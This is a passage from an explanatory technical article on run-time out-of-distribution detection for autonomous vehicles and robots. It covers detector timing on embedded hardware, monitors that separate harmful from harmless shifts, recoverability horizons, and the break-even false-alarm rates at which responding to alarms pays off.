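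They also tested the method on lidar, using a small real racing car that steered by 21 laser beams. Its controller was trained in a simulator without reflective surfaces. On the real track, a shiny wall can deflect a beam, so the sensor registers open space where the wall is. The detector gave a warning before 80% to 82% of the crashes, about 10 to 13 scans ahead, and roughly a fifth of its warnings were false. These results are clearly worse than those with camera images, though the crashes were real and nobody had staged the shift.

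### Motion and compact codes

An autoencoder that reconstructs colour images also learns what the background looks like, so it may treat any new street as unusual. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) replaces the images with optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between consecutive frames. The detector takes six steps of motion from seven frames. One encoder compresses the horizontal motion into 12 numbers, and another does the same for the vertical motion. Without using a decoder, the detector then scores how far these numbers are from those expected in ordinary driving.

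In simulated streets, this detector had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 for rain and for dangerous movements such as a car cutting in. An autoencoder that reconstructs images, similar to Cai and Koutsoukos's, reached at most 0.79. Feng and colleagues also trained the detectors on simulated streets and tested them on real ones, and vice versa. The motion detector's AUROC fell by no more than 0.064, while the two image-based autoencoders scored about 0.5 or lower in six of eight comparisons.

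The first version again produced many false alarms despite a high AUROC. With the threshold set to catch 95% of dangerous movements, fewer than half of the inputs it flagged were OOD. Fitting the expected distribution of codes to the training data raised that share to 83%. Detection took 7.6 ms per frame on a workstation. Motion provides little information when visibility is close to zero, so Feng and colleagues propose a separate image-based score for thick fog and darkness.

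Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, wanted the detector to identify the cause of a shift as well. They trained an autoencoder with a stronger penalty on its code, which encourages each number in the code to respond to a different feature of the scene. They selected the five of the 30 numbers that varied most with rain and brightness, then used one as an indicator for rain and another for brightness.

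In their simulations, heavy rain set off the general alarm and the rain indicator but not the brightness indicator, while an unfamiliar road set off only the general alarm. A car could use this difference to select a response, such as steering with radar when rain spoils the camera image. Their simulated car switched controllers after an alarm, but the backup was CARLA's own autopilot, which gets its information about the road from the simulator's internal data and has no equivalent in a real car.

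On one processor core, the detector took 400 ms per frame with all 30 numbers and 74 ms with five. Frames arrived every 77 ms, so the five-number version had 3 ms to spare on average. The alarm came an average of 12.6 frames after the shift, or about one second. The simulated car, moving at 0.5 m/s, covered half a metre in that time, but the car in the running example would cover 26 m.

### Small robots and slow frames

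An average computing time below the frame period isn't enough if some frames take much longer to process. Duckietown's *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* describes an experiment in which a small wheeled robot, controlled by a cheap single-board computer (a Raspberry Pi), drove towards an unfamiliar obstacle. A detector of the kind Ramakrishna and colleagues use was supposed to trigger an emergency stop once the obstacle was within 60 cm. The robot stopped 14.5 cm from the obstacle on average, but hit it in 5 of 40 runs.

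In the five collisions, the last score was above the threshold but came too late. The last two scores had both taken longer than the median to compute, and the detector does not process new images while it is busy. If the obstacle crosses the 60 cm line just after the detector has picked up an image, the robot has to wait for that score and the next one. Lowering the threshold could have prevented all five collisions, but the robot would have stopped more often for obstacles that were still far away.

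Engineers can speed up a detector by shrinking the images and storing the network's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) searched automatically for good combinations of image size and weight precision on a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. They cut the compact-code detector's response time by 37.5%, which lowered its AUROC by 3.5%. The motion detector's response time fell by 51.2% and its AUROC by 0.7%.

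How far the images can be shrunk depends on the shift. With colour images 26 pixels wide, the compact-code detector still detected unusual brightness (AUROC 0.823) but did no better than chance on rain (AUROC 0.5), probably because the raindrops had disappeared in the smaller images. The Jetson ran the uncompressed motion detector at 20 frames a second and the smallest compressed version at 40, but only when no other program was using the processor, which a driving robot would also need for steering.

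Feng and colleagues had to give up more accuracy to run their detector on an older Raspberry Pi, where the full version took about half a second per frame. They reduced it from six steps of motion to one, converted it to 8-bit integers and added Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for neural networks. This cut the time to 58 ms, enough for 17 frames a second. But even before the conversion to integers, using only one step had lowered the share of correct flags for dangerous movements from 79% to 37%. The 58 ms robot detector is therefore less accurate than the 7.6 ms workstation detector, as well as slower.

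Running a detector on an accelerator can slow it down. When Feng and colleagues moved an image-reconstructing autoencoder to the Edge TPU, its running time rose from 347 to 492 ms. Most of the decoder could not run on the accelerator, and sending data back over USB took more time than the accelerator saved.

For simpler scores on stronger hardware, computation is no longer the main source of delay. Almansour and Tonguz timed three open-source libraries on a Tesla T4, a data-centre graphics processor, using aerial photographs. Six methods that judge one image at a time took 0.15 to 3.7 ms, not counting the network that produces the features. Their AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.77 on a shift that reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 84%. Tests that compare a window of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training data generally detected the shift more reliably, but filling such a window at 20 frames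 a second takes 0.8 to 3.2 seconds.

### Fast checks with slower reasoning

Large pretrained models can recognise dangers that the detectors above cannot represent. For example, a drone's landing software may identify a landing pad with high confidence even when burning debris covers it. A vision-language model, which can describe an image and answer questions about it, may well recognise the danger, but it needs time to generate its answer.

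*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports 125 tests of a monitor on a mobile robot, with the large models running on external servers. The monitor classified 91.2% of the scenes correctly and took 6 seconds on average to answer, with a range of 2.5 to 25 seconds. The paper calls this strong real-time performance, which may be fair for a slow indoor robot, but the car in the running example would travel 162 m in the average time and 680 m in the longest.

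*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that slow diagnosis can cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent. One way to avoid this delay is to do without the large model at run time. *RC-NF* (2026) fits a normalising flow to the movements of a robot arm and the objects it handles. It detects abnormal movements within 100 ms and can then return the arm to a safe starting position. But such a monitor learns what is normal for particular tasks and cannot determine whether a new situation is dangerous. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) likewise uses only the embeddings of a pretrained vision model, and aims to show where in the image the anomaly is.

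A fast check can also decide when to consult a slow model. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, tested on real and simulated drones and on simulated cars. The fast check uses a relatively small language model to turn each observation into an embedding, then compares it with embeddings from earlier normal operation. If even the most similar one is too different, the check raises an alarm. It runs 20 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots. Sinha and colleagues report that this is 357 times as fast as querying OpenAI's GPT-4 over the internet, which implies about 18 seconds for a GPT-4 answer.

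After an alarm, a large language model receives a description of the scene and either classifies the anomaly as harmless or selects one of several prepared responses. A drone, for example, might continue to its landing pad or land in a nearby field. Sinha and colleagues assume that the answer arrives within a fixed number of time steps. Until then, the controller chooses only movements that keep both the original plan and the prepared responses possible.

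This protects the vehicle only if it can keep its options available until the answer arrives. A drone can hover while it waits. A car on a freeway would cover 480 m in 18 seconds at full speed, so it would have to slow down well before the answer came, and a stopped car on a freeway is also a hazard. The guarantee also depends on K, which Sinha and colleagues estimate from a strict answer format and field tests of the network connection. The connection can still be slower in use than it was in the tests.

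This design lets the fast check trigger falsely more often, because a false trigger leads to some caution instead of an emergency stop. Suppose the slow model takes six seconds to answer, and the designers of the car in the running example let it spend 1% of its time waiting for that answer. The fast check may then trigger about once every ten minutes, or on one ordinary frame in 12,000 instead of one in 7.2 million. With Gaussian scores and an AUROC of 0.991, it would catch about a third of individual OOD frames, compared with 4% at the stricter limit.

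The slow model could then wrongly confirm at most one of the roughly 600 false triggers expected in 100 hours, because the designers tolerate only one false alarm in that time. The robot monitor that took six seconds per answer was wrong in 11 of its 125 tests. If it wrongly confirmed false triggers at that rate, the car would have about 53 false alarms in 100 hours.

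## Which alarms are worth acting on

An alarm that correctly detects a shift can still be useless, either because the shift does not reduce the driving model's accuracy or because the alarm comes too late for the car to respond. False-alarm and miss rates don't measure either problem, because they only compare alarms with shifts.

### Shifts that do no harm

A shift is harmful if it raises the model's risk by more than its users will tolerate. The risk is the model's average loss,

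R = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where f(x) is the output, y is the correct output, and ℓ measures how bad the mistake is. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk equal to the error rate.

Suppose a car moves from a city where 10% of its frames show wet road to one where 60% do. If its model gets 1% of frames wrong on both wet and dry roads, the error rate stays at 1%, even though a detector would almost certainly detect the change. If the model gets 1% of dry frames and 5% of wet frames wrong, the error rate rises from 1.4% to 3.4%. A pure concept shift can raise the error rate without changing the inputs.

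In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish OOD inputs from inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those on which the model isn't accurate enough. They work on software that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image, and they cite earlier work showing that a model can succeed on some OOD inputs and fail on some ordinary ones. The painted-line episodes that ended without a crash were examples of success on OOD inputs.

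OOD scores also predict robot failures rather poorly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five on a robot model that completed 40% of its simulated tasks. The scores' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures and the share of successes that a method classifies correctly, ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On a real robot, the Mahalanobis distance did a little better, at 0.63 to 0.78.

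In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) propose testing whether a decision made before the shift is still nearly the best one. In one experiment, pictures of clothing, footwear and accessories represented customer demand, and a shop had divided its shelf space among the three groups. The harmless shift replaced some kinds of clothing with others but kept each group's share of demand the same, so the old division was still the best. A harmful shift changed the shares.

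With both shifts at 90% of full strength, a test that compared input distributions raised an alarm in all 50 runs of the harmless shift, when nothing needed to change, but in only 66% of runs of the harmful one. The decision test raised an alarm in 6% of runs of the harmless shift and 68% of runs of the harmful one. A test for higher costs caught the harmful shift in only 4% of runs, because the old division cost about as much as before, even though a better one had become available.

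Zheng and colleagues also applied the test to the police zones that Atlanta used from December 2011 to March 2019. A detector that used only call and response data exceeded its threshold at every check. The decision test first raised an alarm in June 2016. The plan that replaced the old zones reduced workload imbalance by 43%, so a much better plan existed by the time they were replaced, but nobody can verify that switching first became worthwhile in June 2016.

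The decision test requires a formula for how good a decision is, in which only the weights may be unknown. A planner who balances workload against response time has such a formula. A driving model's designers could write down the penalty for a wrong distance estimate, but they would need the true distance to calculate it.

### Reweighting the calibration set

WATCH, the monitor by Prinster and colleagues, tries to ignore mild covariate shifts by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. Its score is based on the model's error, for example |y − f(x)|. A second model learns to tell recent inputs from calibration inputs, which provides an estimate ŵ(x) of how many times as common an input has become. Calibration example i then has the weight

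wᵢ = ŵ(xᵢ) / Σ ŵ(xⱼ),

where the sum includes the new input. The p-value is the total weight of the examples that score higher than the new one, plus a random part of the weight of any ties. These p-values feed a test martingale.

Suppose a calibration set contains 90 dry frames and 10 wet ones, and the model's error is larger on every wet frame than on any dry one. Without weights, a new wet frame with an average error for wet roads has a p-value of about 5%, and a series of such frames would soon set off the alarm. For the city with 60% wet frames, each wet calibration frame gets a weight of 6 and each dry one a weight of 0.44, which raises the new frame's p-value to about 30%.

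In this example, WATCH raises no alarm even though the average error has gone up. Prinster and colleagues call a shift benign if the model's prediction intervals still contain the correct answer at the stated rate, and the reweighting maintains that rate by widening the intervals. A distance estimate of 40 ± 2 m might become 40 ± 6 m. The wider interval is harmless only if the car's controller uses it and leaves more room.

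A second martingale tracks only the inputs, using a nearest-neighbour score. It determines when to start the reweighting, and comparing it with the main martingale suggests a cause for an alarm.

| Main martingale (errors) | Second martingale (inputs) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Shift detected | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Shift detected | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
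| Alarm | No shift detected | Concept shift |

The diagnosis can be wrong. A concept shift that coincides with a mild change in the weather makes both martingales grow, so it looks like an extreme covariate shift. A change in the inputs that the nearest-neighbour score misses looks like a concept shift.

In a test with US medical survey data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's intervals then contained the correct answer more often than before, yet an ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals and did not raise an alarm. In another test, they brightened some CIFAR-10 images. When just under half of the images were slightly brighter, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH raised one when 70% of the images were much brighter.

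With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect concept shifts on three data sets, while an earlier method that tracks the error rate directly took 537, 603 and 803. Most of this advantage disappeared when the methods only had to meet an average run length of 20,000 observations before a false alarm. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the version of the earlier method that checks every observation took 111, 154 and 193.

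WATCH also depends on the model that estimates the weights. In a simulated example, it tolerated a shift when a neural network estimated the weights, but raised an alarm for the same shift when the weights came from a simple linear classifier, which couldn't separate old inputs from new ones. An alarm for an "extreme" shift may therefore just mean that the weights are poorly estimated.

WATCH's guarantee also holds only if each observation doesn't depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a later revision, after finding a counterexample to their original theorem. Video violates it because each frame depends most on the one just before it. The most serious obstacle for a car is that WATCH needs the correct output for every input it scores.

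### Estimating the risk from a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, need correct labels for only a small share of the inputs. An auxiliary model labels the rest, and the correctly labelled inputs show how far its labels distort the result. With equal trust in both sources, the estimated risk is

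(average loss on unlabelled inputs, using auxiliary labels)
+ (average loss on labelled inputs, using correct labels)
− (average loss on labelled inputs, using auxiliary labels).

Suppose the error rate on the unlabelled frames is 8% when measured with the auxiliary labels. On the labelled frames, it is 9% with the auxiliary labels and 12% with the correct ones. The estimate is 8 + 12 − 9 = 11%. It is right on average even if the auxiliary model is bad, because the correction removes the model's bias. A good auxiliary model makes the estimate more precise, and the method relies less on a bad one by multiplying the two auxiliary terms (the 8 and the 9) by a factor learned from earlier data.

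The monitor averages these estimates from the start of the stream and calculates a lower confidence limit that holds at all times. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original risk plus a tolerance. An alarm is false if the average risk has risen by no more than the tolerance, even if the inputs have changed enough to justify an alarm from a test for any change.

In the main experiment, each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the images gradually became noisier. The true average risk exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. A monitor without labels never raised one. When a language model answered increasingly difficult questions, the risk exceeded the tolerance at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms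 at about steps 500 and 530.

The unlabelled data shortened the delay by 20% in one case and 12% in the other, a useful but modest improvement. The permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is generous. At 20 frames a second, the 160 steps between the harm and the alarm would take 128 seconds, and the car would travel about 3.5 km in that time. It would also need more than one correct label a second.

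Averaging the error rate from the start makes a late shift hard to notice. If the error rate is 5% for three hours and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another hour to reach 10%, even with perfect labels. The method therefore suits a manufacturer that checks a sample of a fleet's recordings and decides when to retrain the model, but it cannot be used to decide when a car should brake.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a model's stated probabilities still match what happens, so it too needs to know every outcome. If the model gives a 90% chance that an obstacle is less than 40 m away and the distance turns out to be exactly 40 m, the monitor records 0.9. It raises an alarm when the distribution of these numbers changes. A model that becomes overconfident can set it off even if its average error stays the same, but one that has always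 been overconfident does not. In simulations, the monitor detected changes about as often as the best of seven standard detectors, though much later when the change affected only some kinds of input.

Monitors without labels must make assumptions about the shift instead. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks how much models disagree about the new inputs, and proves that this detects a loss of accuracy only for certain kinds of change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a label-free monitor for models that predict from tables of data. In a simulation with two classes, rotating the boundary between them was harmful, but sliding the inputs along the boundary was not. The monitor ignored small slides but raised alarms for larger ones. It also raised alarms for some harmless shifts in real data, which the paper describes as a realistic limit for monitors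 without labels.

### Responses and their costs

For now, a car that has to react within seconds will get some alarms for harmless shifts. How much these alarms matter depends on how the car responds to them.

Slowing down is the least disruptive response. When the car in the running example brakes from 27 to 20 m/s, which takes one second, its stopping distance falls from 57 m to 33 m. Driving at the lower speed for ten seconds delays the passengers by less than three seconds. But slowing down may not be enough, as the robotaxi in San Antonio slowed down before it entered the flood.

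Stopping protects against more hazards ahead of the car but creates a hazard behind it, especially on a freeway. Switching to another controller avoids both problems if that controller doesn't depend on the spoiled input. The manufacturer has to build and test the second controller, which will probably drive less well in ordinary conditions, since otherwise it would be the main controller.

A remote operator can recognise that an alarm is harmless, but the car has to slow down or stop while it waits for the answer, as it does when it waits for a slow language model. Remote help is also most likely to fail when a shift affects many cars at once, as it did in the San Francisco power cut.

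Some responses take much longer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) suggests that alarms can prompt engineers to retrain the driving model and the detector, and to revise the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough). These responses can help with a lasting shift, and a delay of minutes makes little difference.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, measured how much the choice of response matters. In their simulation, a robot arm carried objects past the terminals of a charged battery. A conductive object close to both terminals at once could cause a short circuit. A filter looked three steps ahead and replaced any movement that would bring the object too close.

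In a robot experiment, the filter stayed the same and only the robot's response to a rejected movement changed. When the robot held still, it completed 28 to 30 percentage points fewer tasks than when it backed away, and it made no fewer hazardous approaches. Holding still may have failed because the robot's control model could repeat the movement that the filter had just rejected. Two responses that changed the planned movement as little as possible allowed more hazardous approaches than backing away did. By contrast, the rule for what counted as too close made little difference once each version had a suitable safety margin. The ranking of responses doesn't carry over to a car on a freeway, which can't back away, but the size of the differences is a reason to test alarms together with the responses they trigger.

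### The last moment at which a response works

An alarm has to come before the recoverability horizon, the latest moment at which an available response still has a stated chance of success. If an obstacle becomes visible 100 m ahead and the car needs 57 m to stop, it must start braking within 43 m, or about 31 frames. A detector that needs 8 frames is fast enough, but one that needs 126 is too slow. If rain halves the braking force, the car needs about 110 m to stop, so even an immediate alarm would come too late, and the car would have had to slow down when the rain began.

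In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this horizon for simulated robot arms controlled by OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. During each attempt at a task, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps, so they could return to any saved moment and try different responses from the same situation, which is impossible with a real robot. From 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed, they produced 128,340 branches.

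In one response, the model simply continued, with small random disturbances to its movements. In the other, a scripted recovery, the arm paused, in some cases lowered and opened its gripper, pulled back and then returned control to the model. Let Q(t, a) be the probability that response a, started at step t, completes the task before the limit of 220 steps. Then

horizon = latest t for which the largest Q(t, a) is at least τ.

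They mainly used τ = 0.5. They ran four branches for each response at each saved moment, and up to 16 where the result was close. They estimated Q cautiously, so two successes in four branches did not count as a 50% chance.

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 attempts at tasks with altered scenes. Only 14 of these failures included a saved moment from which continuing had a good enough chance of success. Adding the scripted recovery as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32 failures, neither response had a good enough chance from any saved moment, so even a perfect alarm could not have prevented them.

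Where there was a horizon, its median was step 44 when continuing was the only option and step 64 when both responses were available. In failures where the robot dropped an object, the horizon for continuing alone typically came 34 steps before the drop. An alarm triggered only by a visible mistake would therefore often come too late.

The scripted recovery did not always help. For π0.5, it made 25 of 55 failures recoverable, the same number as continuing. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding more noise to its movements, the recovery made 41 of 87 failures recoverable, compared with 51 for continuing. The horizon therefore depends on the robot, the response and the time left, and engineers would have to measure it again after changing any of them.

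One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for some time. For OpenVLA-OFT, it caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133, long after most horizons. This was partly because the horizons came so early that an alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

A late alarm can still save time if the robot gives up a hopeless attempt and starts again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether this saves more time than false alarms waste. They measured time in resets, where one reset is the time needed to return the robot and the objects to their starting positions, and assumed that a typical successful attempt takes 0.1 resets.

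Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that set off the alarm, and c the cost of one step. If failures last T steps on average and the alarm comes at step t, stopping early saves c(T − t) for each detected failure. The average saving per attempt is

p · d · c · (T − t).

A false alarm stops an attempt that would have succeeded. It costs one reset plus the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the cost of the steps that the stopped attempt no longer needs. Call this total K, and let f be the share of successful attempts with a false alarm. The average loss per attempt is

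(1 − p) · f · K.

The two amounts are equal at the break-even rate

f* = p · d · c · (T − t) / ((1 − p) · K).

For OpenVLA-OFT, p is 0.137, d is 0.879 and T − t is 220 − 133 = 87 steps. A typical success takes 97 steps, so c is 0.1/97, and each detected failure saves the equivalent of 0.09 resets. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of K = 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.24 resets. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 1.01%, but the monitor's rate was 7.25%.

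In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would detect about 121 failures and save 11 resets. It would also stop about 63 attempts that would have succeeded, adding 78 resets. Using the monitor raised the average number of resets per completed task from 0.297 to 0.381. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, resetting OpenVLA-OFT after each alarm would be worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less, because a failed attempt wastes much less than a reset uses. The monitor was tuned for a rate of 5%, a common choice that was already too high to justify resetting.

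The usual measures of detection did not reveal this. The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on five criteria based on accuracy or timing, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed that a monitor was better than never intervening. Part of the reason is that every failure ran to the 220-step limit, so a score that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. Restricting the comparison to the early part of each attempt lowered the progress monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

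Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery, which costs less than a reset, reduced the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, but the total was still not clearly below the cost of never intervening. Alarms did lower the cost in some cases where failures were more common. With the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a monitor based on the model's internal features lowered it in three of six evaluations, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed.

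These results come from simulations of tabletop tasks, with 481 variants based on ten basic tasks. The penalty for a reset is an assumption, although the conclusion for the progress monitor held when the penalty for a typical attempt was between 0.05 and 0.5 times that of a reset. The most important limit is that all 262 failures were timeouts, which only wasted time, so a missed failure was never much worse than a slow success.

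### When a missed failure can injure someone

The same formula gives a different answer if failures do damage. Suppose each failure that runs its course causes harm worth h resets, and an alarm prevents that harm in a share r of the failures it detects. Detecting a failure then saves c(T − t) + r · h on average. K also rises by h · p/(1 − p), because the new attempt after a false alarm can fail and cause harm too.

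The table shows the resulting break-even rates with the other OpenVLA-OFT numbers unchanged.

| Harm per failure, in resets | Alarm prevents all harm | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 11% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 82% | 41% | 8.2% |

If the alarm always comes in time, the monitor is worthwhile at its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25% when a failure does as much harm as 0.6 resets. An injury would surely do far more harm than that. The progress monitor was not worthwhile mainly because the failures it caught did little harm.

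As the harm h grows, the break-even rate approaches d · r, the share of all failures in which the alarm prevents the harm, so timing becomes more important than the exact severity of the harm. If the alarm prevents harm in only 5% of failures, stopping 7.25% of successful attempts isn't worthwhile however serious the injury, because repeating them causes more injuries than the alarm prevents.

A car's response to a false alarm can itself cause a crash. Suppose the driving model would cause one crash every 10,000 hours without a monitor, and responding to alarms prevents half of these crashes, or one every 20,000 hours. At one false alarm per 100 hours, the car would respond needlessly 200 times for each crash prevented. Responding to alarms therefore reduces the number of crashes only if fewer than one in 200 needless responses causes a crash.

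Slowing to 20 m/s would probably meet that condition, but an emergency stop in dense freeway traffic might not. The condition becomes stricter as the driving model improves. If the model caused only one crash every million hours, the condition would require that fewer than one needless response in 20,000 cause a crash. The manufacturer would then need a gentler response or a detector with far fewer false alarms.
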